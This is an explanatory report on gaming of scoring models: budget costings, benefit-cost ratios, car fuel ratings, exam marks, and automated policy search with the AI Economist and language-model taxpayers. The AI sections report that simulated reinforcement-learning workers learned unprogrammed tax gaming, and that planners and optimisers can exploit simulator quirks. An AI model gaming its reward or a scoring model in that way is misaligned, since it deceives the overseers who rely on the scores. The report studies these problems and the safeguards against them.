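A further problem is that overruns are uneven. Suppose ten projects are estimated at £100 million each, and nine cost exactly that but the tenth costs £380 million. An uplift of 28 per cent would correct the total budget but leave every individual estimate wrong. Eliasson would prefer governments to cancel or redesign the tenth project when its cost starts to rise. Swedish governments seldom do, since a new plan usually drops only a few of the old projects, and often none. Promoters who know this have a strong incentive to get their projects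 into the plan with low estimates. The Green Book's partial solution, for local authorities that compete for grants, is to agree in advance how far costs can rise before the government refuses to pay more.

### Britain's move away from a pass mark

During the 2025 review of the Green Book, local authorities and others complained to HM Treasury that some projects could get money only if their benefit-cost ratio was above a set value, such as 1 or 2. They said that this made the ratio "a target to hit", and that people spent too much effort finding benefits they could express in pounds. These complaints came from people who bid for the money, and the review doesn't measure how common the practice was or check whether ratios bunched just above those values.

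Under the 2026 edition, officials should not reject a project just because its ratio is below a particular value. A project with a ratio below one may be acceptable if it has large benefits that nobody can price, but officials should examine it closely. They may use ratios to compare ways of meeting the same objective, but not to rank projects with different objectives.

Dropping the pass mark removes the reward for moving a ratio from 1.9 to 2.0. But it also gives more weight to benefits without a price, such as a better business environment, and outsiders will find it harder to show that a promoter exaggerated those. A promoter whose project can't reach 2 may now put the effort into describing these benefits instead.

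Changes to the model itself may also raise benefit-cost ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) reports that two independent academics have recommended cutting the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent, which would raise the ratios of most long-lived projects without changing their designs. The Treasury had not decided whether to accept the advice when it published the report in June 2026.

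The government has also begun to publish the business cases for major projects. Once enough are available, outsiders will be able to check whether ratios still cluster just above 1 or 2, and eventually compare the forecasts with what the projects cost and how many people used them.

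## Economic simulations that optimise policy automatically

In most of the cases so far, people drafted the proposals and looked for a better score by hand, one costing or redesign at a time. Since 2020, researchers have built programs that automate this search. The best known is the AI Economist, which a team from Harvard University and the software company Salesforce developed between 2020 and 2022. Its "planner" sets income tax rates in a simulated economy and adjusts them according to how simulated workers respond.

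### Workers and a planner that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which four or ten workers move around a grid, gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. A game lasts ten tax years. Each year a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income bands, in steps of 5 percentage points, which gives about 1.8 billion possible sets of rates. The tax goes back to the workers in equal shares.

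Both the workers and the planner use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions partly at random and gradually learns to repeat those that bring a reward. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with the effort of earning them. The planner's reward is a welfare score. Each side keeps changing the other's conditions, which makes learning unstable, so the researchers first trained the workers without taxes and then phased taxes in. The main training phase took a billion steps, or about ten million simulated tax years.

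The researchers tried two welfare scores. One averages the workers' own rewards, with more weight on poorer workers. The other is

score = equality × productivity,

where productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0 (one worker owns everything) to 1 (all own the same).

The product of equality and productivity is weighted towards poorer workers, though it looks like an even compromise. With four workers, a coin adds 2 points if the poorest owns it, 1.33 if the second poorest does, 0.67 if the third poorest does, and nothing if the richest does. Workers with 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins therefore score 40, the same as four workers with 10 coins each. For a planner using this score, the richest worker's output counts only through the tax and trade it brings to the others. Some people would defend that as a political choice, but few would notice it in a headline about balancing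 equality and productivity.

### Results against standard tax schedules

The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a very simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the building game, the planner's equality × productivity score was more than 12 per cent higher than the formula's with four workers, and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a gain of 16 per cent.

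The comparison was reasonably fair to Saez, because in 2022 the researchers tried many values for how strongly people respond to tax and used whichever made the formula perform best. They attribute part of the gain to the formula's assumption that one person's choices don't affect another's income. In the game, a higher tax on the most skilled worker led that worker to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the income of the poorest.

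But the planner's tax schedule is hard to interpret. In one version of the game, the planner set the highest rates on middle incomes and low rates on either side. The rates also changed with the layout of the map, and Zheng and colleagues write that the game is too complex to explain them intuitively. An outsider would struggle to tell whether such a schedule rests on a sound principle or on a quirk of the game.

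### Workers who time their income

The simulated workers learnt to reduce their tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 20 per cent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70. Alternating saves tax only where rates fall as income rises. The workers did it under the planner's schedule and under Saez's, which in this game taxed high incomes more lightly, but not under a version of the American federal schedule.

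Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than evasion because the workers could not hide income. The gaming reduced the planner's revenue somewhat, though the planner still raised more than the other schedules did. Nobody had programmed the workers to look for the weakness. *Can AI model economic choices?*, an assessment by the American think tank Brookings, suggests that simulated taxpayers might therefore help to find loopholes in proposed tax laws. A finance ministry could test a draft on them before publishing it.

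### A test with human players

The 2020 paper also describes a test with human players. Zheng and colleagues paid Americans on an online work platform to play the game in groups of four, with a performance bonus of up to $10. The first round of experiments had 58 players and the second had 57. They faced a fixed tax schedule taken from the simulations, whereas the planner that produced the 16 per cent gain could change the rates every year.

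In the first round, the fixed schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality × productivity and clearly beat only the no-tax game. In the second round, the researchers used a score that gave more weight to poorer players, and the schedule beat all three alternatives.

This is encouraging, since the schedule worked with people despite being learnt entirely from software. But the researchers first had to switch off trading, because they could not find a usable way for people to do it, and cut the income bands to a third of their size, because people earned less. The players also blocked one another from reaching wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learnt to do. Because the test used the same game, it can't show how the schedule would work in an economy where people change careers or hire tax advisers. Brookings thinks a useful simulation would need a far more realistic economy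 and workers who are less "preternaturally rational".

### The pandemic version

In 2021 the team applied the method to Covid-19, using American data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulate 50 states and Washington, D.C., which choose how strict their restrictions are, and a federal government that chooses how much to pay citizens directly. The score for each government is

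score = α × health + (1 − α) × economy,

where α is the weight on health. The researchers set each α to the value that made the government's real decisions look best. The program then chose federal payments of $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. When they made the federal government care four times as much about health relative to the economy, average payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

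Changing one number therefore multiplied the recommended spending by about 125. The weight is a value judgment, so neither answer is an error. But an official who wanted large or small payments could look for the weight that produced them, then announce that a simulation had recommended the policy. The research agenda in *Position*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, includes voting on the objectives of such systems. If people voted on the weights before anyone ran the search, officials could not pick them afterwards to get the result they wanted.

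### The ethics review and the limits on access

Before releasing the pandemic version, Salesforce commissioned a review of it from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* lists the five risks the reviewers identified. Most concern unintentional misuse, such as officials trusting the results too much or applying the code to another country without the right data. The fourth is that officials might deliberately adapt open code to serve their own interests, "tweaking parameters and outcomes until they achieve the desired outcome".

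One of Salesforce's responses was to leave interactive controls off the public website, which shows only a summary of findings and charts. This stops a minister's adviser or a journalist from moving a slider until a convenient answer appears, but it would not stop a ministry that employs programmers.

Anyone who wanted the code had to give a name, an email address, an affiliation and an intended use, and agree to a code of conduct. Registration leaves a record and may deter people with a reputation to lose. But an official could register truthfully, run the simulation a thousand times in private and publish one result, and Salesforce would not know how many runs the official had discarded. According to Salesforce's *The First Simulation Card for Ethical AI Simulations*, the company had also released its general framework for building such simulations, which anyone could modify. A capable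 team could have used that framework to build its own pandemic model.

Salesforce also published the model's limits, partly in a "simulation card" that sets out its data, assumptions and intended uses. According to the card, for example, the data do not distinguish between social groups. Publishing these limits helps readers who might otherwise trust the model too much, and critics can quote them. It does little against deliberate manipulation, because the card describes the original model and people who alter the code don't have to write a new card.

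In 2022, however, the team promised to release the code for its tax game openly, saying that transparency mattered more while the simulation was so unrealistic. The two decisions are consistent if the danger grows with realism, since a more realistic model is more useful both to honest analysts and to anyone who wants to misuse its authority.

### What automation changes

A drafter in Congress can ask CBO for a limited number of estimates, and the British Treasury normally has its full package costed twice before a budget. A program with direct access to a model can try thousands of versions overnight, and a wider search finds larger errors in the model as well as better policies. Open tax models already give outsiders direct access. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) describes software that gives a language model similar access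 to DSGE models, a standard type of macroeconomic model. The language model chooses among the policy levers, and the software can copy the whole simulated economy so that many trials start from the same point.

An automated search can also tune a policy to the model without anyone intending it. Suppose a ministry wants an extra €1 billion and uses a program to find the tax change that affects the fewest people. A small group of business owners reports €10 billion of income and pays 40 per cent on it. The model assumes that people report the same income whatever the rate, so the program raises the group's rate to 50 per cent and predicts the full €1 billion. In reality, the owners can delay income or move it abroad, and they report a fifth less. The government then collects 50 per cent of €8 billion, or €4 billion, the same as before.

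The program chose this group because the model ignores how people respond, which makes a high rate on a few people look as reliable as a low rate on many. An experienced official might have doubted that so few taxpayers would yield so much money. The program will avoid the mistake only if someone has accounted for this in the model or in the limits on the search.

### Searching a real tax code

The most practical example comes from the Netherlands, where several benefits and credits shrink at once as people earn more, so many low- and middle-income households lose over 80 cents of each extra euro they earn. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (Verhagen, Schellekens and Garstka, 2025) presents TaxSolver, a program that searches for reforms to the actual tax code. Earlier tax models could only evaluate reforms that someone had already designed.

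The user sets the conditions and the program looks for the rates, income bands and payments that meet them at the lowest cost. In the Dutch example, every household had to keep at least 95 per cent of its current net income, and the budget could change by at most 1.5 per cent. Different versions capped the tax on an extra euro at between 55 and 80 per cent. The program found reforms that met these conditions with about half as many rules. When no reform can meet all the conditions, the program proves this, which could be useful to a minister checking whether their party's promises are compatible.

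The proof that a reform is the best available applies only to the model. The example used 13,500 taxpayers to represent 13.5 million, so each stands for about a thousand people, some of whom may lose more than the model shows. Including changes in behavior is optional and makes the problem harder to solve. An outsider could also infer very little from bunching, because this kind of mathematical search usually ends with several of the conditions only just met. Some households would probably land on exactly 95 per cent even if the ministry had no wish to mislead anyone.

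The Dutch Ministry of Finance already uses the method, according to Verhagen and colleagues, one of whom works there. This isn't evidence of tuning, because a ministry that has to deal with the results of its policies has good reason to want an accurate model. So far this literature contains no clear example of someone using automated search to tune a real tax or benefit proposal. That absence is only weak evidence that nobody has done so, because a private search may leave no public trace.

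### Language models as taxpayers

Newer simulations use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play the taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 simulated workers written biographies based on American census data and had another copy of the same model set the taxes. The resulting schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with current American rates. A plain search through variations on that schedule raised it by 114 per cent.

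A gain of 93 per cent from changing tax rates is implausibly large, and the way the simulation measures welfare may explain much of it. Each simulated worker judges whether it is satisfied with its taxes, and the measure heavily penalises dissatisfaction. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied because it kept at least 65 per cent of its next dollar and paid less than 25 per cent in tax overall. The planner can therefore raise measured welfare by getting workers just past thresholds like these, which exist only in the simulation's text. Karten and colleagues warn that people could misuse the system to design policies that favour select groups. They record everything the simulated workers do so that outsiders can audit it.

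*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over ten years and also reports that a language model set better taxes than Saez's formula. The economy with no taxes was the least productive of all in this simulation, but always the most productive in the AI Economist's game. A sponsor who wanted to raise or cut taxes could therefore cite whichever simulation supported the change.

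### Tests outside the model

Neither of these language-model studies tested its chosen taxes outside its own simulation. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a second language model, but kept the rest of the simulated economy the same. For the pandemic version, Trott and colleagues warned that a policy might fit the simulator too closely, so they changed how strongly infections and unemployment responded to restrictions. Most of the gains remained. This check guards against wrong numbers in the simulator, but not against factors it leaves out, such as people tiring of restrictions.

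They also compared the simulator's forecasts with what happened in early 2021, after the period used to build it. The simulator explained 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variation in deaths. This was a real out-of-sample test, but only under the policies that governments had followed, because nobody could observe the effects of the program's own policy.

Weak testing is common in this field. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which tested them only by judging whether their behaviour looked plausible. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) finds that most such work is not calibrated against real-world data. To address this, *Economic World Model* (2026) proposes training simulated economies to reproduce the paths of real ones. Even a simulation that closely matched real economies might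 still mispredict the effects of new policies, because an optimiser tends to pick options unlike anything in the data.

Trying AI-designed policies on a real population is "not yet feasible", according to *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026). A much easier check would be to run the schedule from one simulation in another built by different researchers, similar to comparing an official tax estimate with those from open models.

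## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and which safeguards have evidence

The table compares the seven cases. "Yardstick" means the rule, baseline or threshold against which officials judge a score.

| Case | Who builds the model | What is public | What proposers adjust | Sharp threshold | Evidence of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates in Congress | CBO and JCT | Budget rules, some models | Proposal, sometimes the yardstick | Often, especially in reconciliation | Strong for particular bills |
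| British fiscal forecast | OBR, using the Treasury's first costings | Methods, sensitivities | Proposal, sometimes the yardstick | Yes, at zero headroom | Strong for aiming at a number, mixed for tuning |
| Drug appraisal in England | The drug company | Methods, but often not prices | Inputs, model and price | A range rather than a point | Strong for favorable assumptions, weak for aiming at the threshold |
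| American bank stress tests | The regulator | Partly public at the Fed until 2025, now fully | Proposal (what the bank owns) | No, but the buffer has a floor | One undocumented example, stronger for banks' own risk models |
| Poverty scores in Colombia | Central government | Officials learned the formula after July 1997 | Inputs | Yes, at 47 | Very strong |
| Roads and railways | Promoters, using official methods | Methods, some forecasts | Inputs, sometimes the design | Sometimes, at a ratio of 1 or 2 | Interviews, but honest selection explains much |
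| Automated policy search | Researchers and ministries | Varies | Proposal, sometimes the yardstick | Only if the user sets one | None yet for a real policy |

### Which conditions matter most

Tuning requires a model that counts some feature wrongly, because otherwise only real improvements would raise the score. It also requires a proposer who gains from a good score whatever the true effect. A drug company receives the agreed price even if the benefit stops when the trial ends. The Dutch finance ministry has less to gain from tuning because it has to deal with the results of its reforms.

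People can manipulate a measure for reasons other than money. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York's high school exit exams from the period when schools had their own teachers mark them. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40 per cent of the core-subject scores that would have been just below a pass mark. In history, students were 14 times as likely to get 65, the main pass mark, as 64, according to Stanford Graduate School of Education. Official rewards for schools and teachers did not explain the pattern. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

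The exams also provide the best evidence on repeated scoring. The rules required a second marking of math and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, so teachers had an official reason to reopen papers that had narrowly failed. When the state banned re-scoring near the pass marks in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 the state had teachers from other schools mark the papers, and the manipulation disappeared. Here the scorers themselves misreported the results, whereas in Congress drafters change the text of a bill and CBO scores it, so the findings may not carry over fully. But drafters who can ask for a new estimate after each change also get many attempts at a small gain.

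Sharp thresholds encourage manipulation, but they probably matter less than the clearest cases suggest. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted fuel economy ratings just enough to qualify for a lower American tax or a better label. A threshold concentrates manipulation among proposers who would otherwise narrowly fail. Researchers often detect manipulation by looking for results bunched just past a threshold, so they are more likely to find it where one exists. German banks underreported the risk of their loans under rules with no pass mark, where a lower risk figure meant a lower capital requirement.

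### Whether disclosure is one of the conditions

People can manipulate a score without seeing the model. Banks bought hedges against the Fed's recession scenario while its models were largely secret, and Colombians went on manipulating their poverty scores after the government hid the new formula. In the Kenyan experiment, however, showing people the standard formula made it less accurate, because they had been bad at guessing what it rewarded. Disclosure therefore seems to matter most when people can't easily guess the model's mistakes or find them by having many drafts scored. In congressional budget scoring they can do both, so disclosure probably matters less there.

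European car ratings offer a different kind of evidence, because the stakes rose while the test stayed the same. Carmakers had used a laboratory test of fuel consumption for about a decade, mainly for labels, advertising and limits on local pollutants. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each carmaker's new cars. It calculates those emissions from the fuel ratings. Several countries began basing car taxes on the ratings too. If carmakers had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

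Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured what happened next with fuel-card records from 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars. The records cover 24 million visits to fuel stations between 2004 and 2015. For each visit, they calculated

gap = (actual consumption − rated consumption) / rated consumption.

The gap between actual and rated fuel consumption was about 12 per cent for the oldest cars in the data. It stayed between 12 and 20 per cent for cars released up to 2006, then rose to almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. Between 2006 and 2014, rated consumption fell from 6.2 to less than 4 litres per 100 kilometres, but actual consumption was still 5.9 litres in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the rated improvement since the policy began was false.

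A change in drivers or driving conditions could also widen the gap, so the researchers controlled for the car's model, fuel type, age and distance driven, as well as the date. The gap still increased in every version of the analysis and for all ten of the most common brands. They call the evidence suggestive because the rule applied to all carmakers, which left no unaffected group for comparison. German drivers' own records show a similar result over a longer period. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), a report by the ICCT, a clean transport research group, found that official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, while actual emissions fell by only 10. About 64 per cent of the official improvement therefore did not occur in actual driving.

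The gap grew this large when a low rating began to spare carmakers fines and lower their customers' taxes. Carmakers knew the test before then, but this alone had not produced such a gap.

According to media and industry accounts, carmakers lowered the ratings by taping over the test car's seams, removing its side mirrors and over-inflating its tires. These tricks are close to misreporting, because customers did not get the car that the laboratory tested. Adjusting an engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds used in the test would instead be tuning, if every car sold had the same engine settings.

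### Does gaming always do harm?

Reynaert and Sallee's main question is who gained from the false ratings, and their answer is that car buyers probably did. False ratings affect buyers in two ways. Suppose a car's true consumption is x, its rating understates this by g, and α is the buyers' awareness of gaming, from 0 (completely fooled) to 1 (fully aware). Buyers then believe that consumption is

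x − (1 − α)g.

Fooled buyers choose the wrong car or buy one they would otherwise not have bought. Reynaert and Sallee call this loss the choice distortion, and it grows with the square of g. Without any regulation, a flattering rating also lets the carmaker charge more, which adds to buyers' losses. With a strict regulation, gaming saves the carmaker the cost of complying honestly, and competition leads it to pass some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices.

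To compare the two effects, they estimated what European buyers value in a car and simulated the Dutch market of 2007. The simulated rule required each carmaker to cut its average rating by 5 per cent. Carmakers that complied honestly raised the prices of inefficient cars relative to efficient ones, which added €1,860 to the median price. The table shows the effect on buyers when carmakers instead gamed their ratings by 5 per cent and nobody noticed.

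| Situation | Effect of gaming on buyers, per household |
|---|---|
| No regulation | −€24 |
| 3 per cent cut required | +€16 |
| 5 per cent cut required | +€215 |
| 10 per cent cut required | +€615 |
| 5 per cent cut required, which cheap technology could achieve | −€375 |

For the 5 per cent cut, buyers gained €232 from lower prices and lost €17 from bad choices. They gained more under stricter rules because gaming avoided more cost. In the last row, the technology costs less than the fuel it saves, so honest compliance would have made buyers better off, and gaming deprived them of that gain. Buyers also lost when the government taxed fuel instead of regulating ratings, since a false rating doesn't reduce anyone's fuel tax.

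These gains leave out the environmental damage. In the simulation, gaming raised average fuel consumption by 6.3 per cent and car sales by 4.6 per cent compared with honest compliance. If carmakers complied only by gaming, the rule could cause more pollution than having no rule, because buyers would wrongly think cars had become cheaper to run and buy more of them. Reynaert and Sallee point out that gaming can benefit society as a whole only if the rule is too strict.

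The simulated rule may have been too strict. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that the cost of complying honestly by changing prices would be justified only if avoiding a ton of CO₂ were worth €286, far above the usual estimates. But the real rule also allowed technical improvements, and the real gap grew by much more than 5 per cent. The simulation gives good reason to think that buyers can gain from being deceived, but it does not measure how much European buyers gained.

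Gaming also hurts honest competitors. In the simulation, a carmaker's profits rose by 38 per cent if it was the only one to game its ratings under the 5 per cent rule, and fell by 16 per cent if it was the only one that didn't. A firm that would prefer to be honest may therefore feel forced to copy its rivals.

In New York, too, manipulation helped some people and hurt others. Dee and colleagues compared students before and after the reforms and found that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. The drop probably occurred because students who had not mastered the introductory material moved on without repeating it. Whether the manipulation was harmful overall depends on whether the pass mark was too high for the students who would otherwise have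 dropped out.

### Grading instead of a pass mark

A scorekeeper can remove the jump in reward at a threshold by making the reward change gradually. The best evidence comes from a tax on home purchases in Scotland. Until December 2014, each tax rate applied to the whole price of the home. The rate rose by 2 percentage points at £250,000, so paying slightly more than that added about £5,000 in tax. *Limiting the distortionary impacts of transaction taxes* (Borbely, 2018) found substantial bunching of sales just below the thresholds under this system. The December 2014 reform applied each rate only to the part of the price between its threshold and the next, which removed the jumps in tax and the incentive to bunch.

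A smooth reward may not reduce total manipulation. The European car rule had no threshold for individual models, and every gram off any model's rating lowered the carmaker's average. The gap between rated and real-world emissions widened across nearly the whole market rather than for a few models near a limit. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 proposals, 50 proposals gained an average of 2.5 points through manipulation under a pass mark, or 125 in total. If all 1,000 gained half a point under a graded reward, the total would be 500. Grading might still be better, because a half-point error would change each proposal's funding only slightly, while a small error under a pass mark can lead to the wrong decision.

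The main drawback is that many decisions are hard to make by degrees. A ministry can give more money to a better project, but Congress has to either pass a bill or reject it.

### Using several models

An independent second model can expose favorable assumptions. The independent estimates that NICE used to commission were usually less favorable than the companies' own, which is good evidence that a second model changes the estimate. Nobody seems to have tested whether expecting a second model makes companies submit less optimistic ones. Hennessy and Goodhart's result that averaging models reduces spending on manipulation is purely theoretical.

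A second model is expensive, which is partly why NICE now relies on reviewers who test the company's model. A second model also helps little if it shares the first one's data and mistakes. A proposer can quote whichever result is most favorable unless the rules specify in advance how to combine them.

### Publishing sensitivities with the score

If a scorekeeper shows how much a score depends on each doubtful assumption, readers can give less weight to a score that relies heavily on one of them. Only theory suggests that this would discourage tuning, and British experience is not encouraging. The OBR publishes headroom with and without the planned rises in fuel duty, but ministers have kept postponing them. In the United States, CBO published its estimate of the extra tax revenue from IRS funding beside the official score, which still excluded that revenue.

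In both cases the rule depended on a single official figure, so the more cautious figure had no force. A stronger safeguard would apply the rule to the cautious figure. For example, Britain could require a surplus even if fuel duty stays frozen. This would remove the reward for assuming that fuel duty will rise, though ministers could look for another assumption that the cautious figure didn't correct.

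Publishing sensitivities takes staff time. It also shows proposers which features to adjust, so it has some of the same drawbacks as publishing the model.

### Checking scores against outcomes

According to the European Environment Agency, EU law requires the European Commission to compare cars' official ratings with their fuel or energy use on the road. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry meters that record this use and the distance driven. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, analysed data from about 8 million cars. Combustion cars registered in 2023, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 19 per cent more CO2 than their official ratings. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery charged from the mains, emitted 401 per cent more, up from 265 per cent for those registered in 2021.

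The plug-in figure arises mainly because the official formula overestimates how far people drive on the battery. Carmakers benefit from this overestimate when they sell more plug-in hybrids, but they are not necessarily deceiving anyone, since drivers decide how often to charge their cars.

The meters are very good at detecting false scores, but they had not reduced the gap by 2023. Only the official ratings counted towards a carmaker's target, so carmakers faced no penalty for bad results on the road. Díaz and colleagues propose that the Commission tighten a carmaker's future targets if its gap grows. The law already requires the Commission to study such a correction, but nobody has tried it.

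Checking a model's estimates against outcomes takes time. The data available in June 2026 covered cars registered up to 2023, and it may take decades to learn a railway's full benefits. Checking also requires an observable outcome, which CBO seldom has for a law that changes an existing program.

### Keeping part of the test back

A scorekeeper can publish most of a model but withhold one part until proposers can no longer adjust their proposals to it. A transport ministry could publish its equations, then test every scheme against a population growth forecast it chooses after the deadline. The Fed does something similar if it announces its final recession scenario after the date on which it records banks' balance sheets.

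The New York exams are an accidental example of a partly hidden formula. Only the markers had the chart that converted points into a final score, so students could hardly aim for exactly 65, but the teachers who marked the exams could and did. The Kenyan experiment supports hiding a whole formula when people guess it badly. But none of the studies compares a partly hidden policy model with a fully public one, so the case for partial hiding in government decisions rests mainly on theory, including Leitner and Williams's work on stress tests.

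Outsiders cannot check the hidden part for mistakes. Hiding it gives limited protection if it is predictable, as the Fed's recession scenarios were. An honest proposer may also be unable to plan for it.

### Updating on a schedule

New versions of a model can remove known weaknesses before proposers have fully exploited them. The replacement of Europe's old car test is the clearest evidence that updating helps. In German drivers' records, the gap under the old test grew from 4 per cent in 2001 to about 37 per cent in 2016. The new test began in 2017, and Díaz and colleagues report a gap of about 8 per cent for 2018. Their latest figures, from the same source, are 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023.

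Fuel-card data also show the gap for petrol and diesel cars growing again from 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), so part of the large improvement has been lost. Some of that improvement must have come from the new test being more realistic, and a test that was only newer might have narrowed the gap less. The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which failed partly because nobody updated it, is further evidence for updating.

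Scheduling a correction in advance provokes political opposition because those who stand to lose know it is coming. European law calls for a correction to the emissions formula for plug-in hybrids in 2027. Popa (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, reports that models with an official figure of 24 grams per kilometre emitted 145, and that carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled.

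Announcing a change in advance also lets people act before it takes effect. Scotland published new property tax rates before they took effect on 1 April 2015. Borbely found that buyers timed their purchases to get the better rate, and those buying homes for more than £333,000 had a reason to buy before the change. Similarly, a sponsor who expects a stricter cost model next year could rush a bill through before then.

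Frequent updates can make a model easier to exploit, as refitting did in the earlier example with texts and calls. The method from the Kenyan study avoids this, but it requires knowing how easily people can change each feature.
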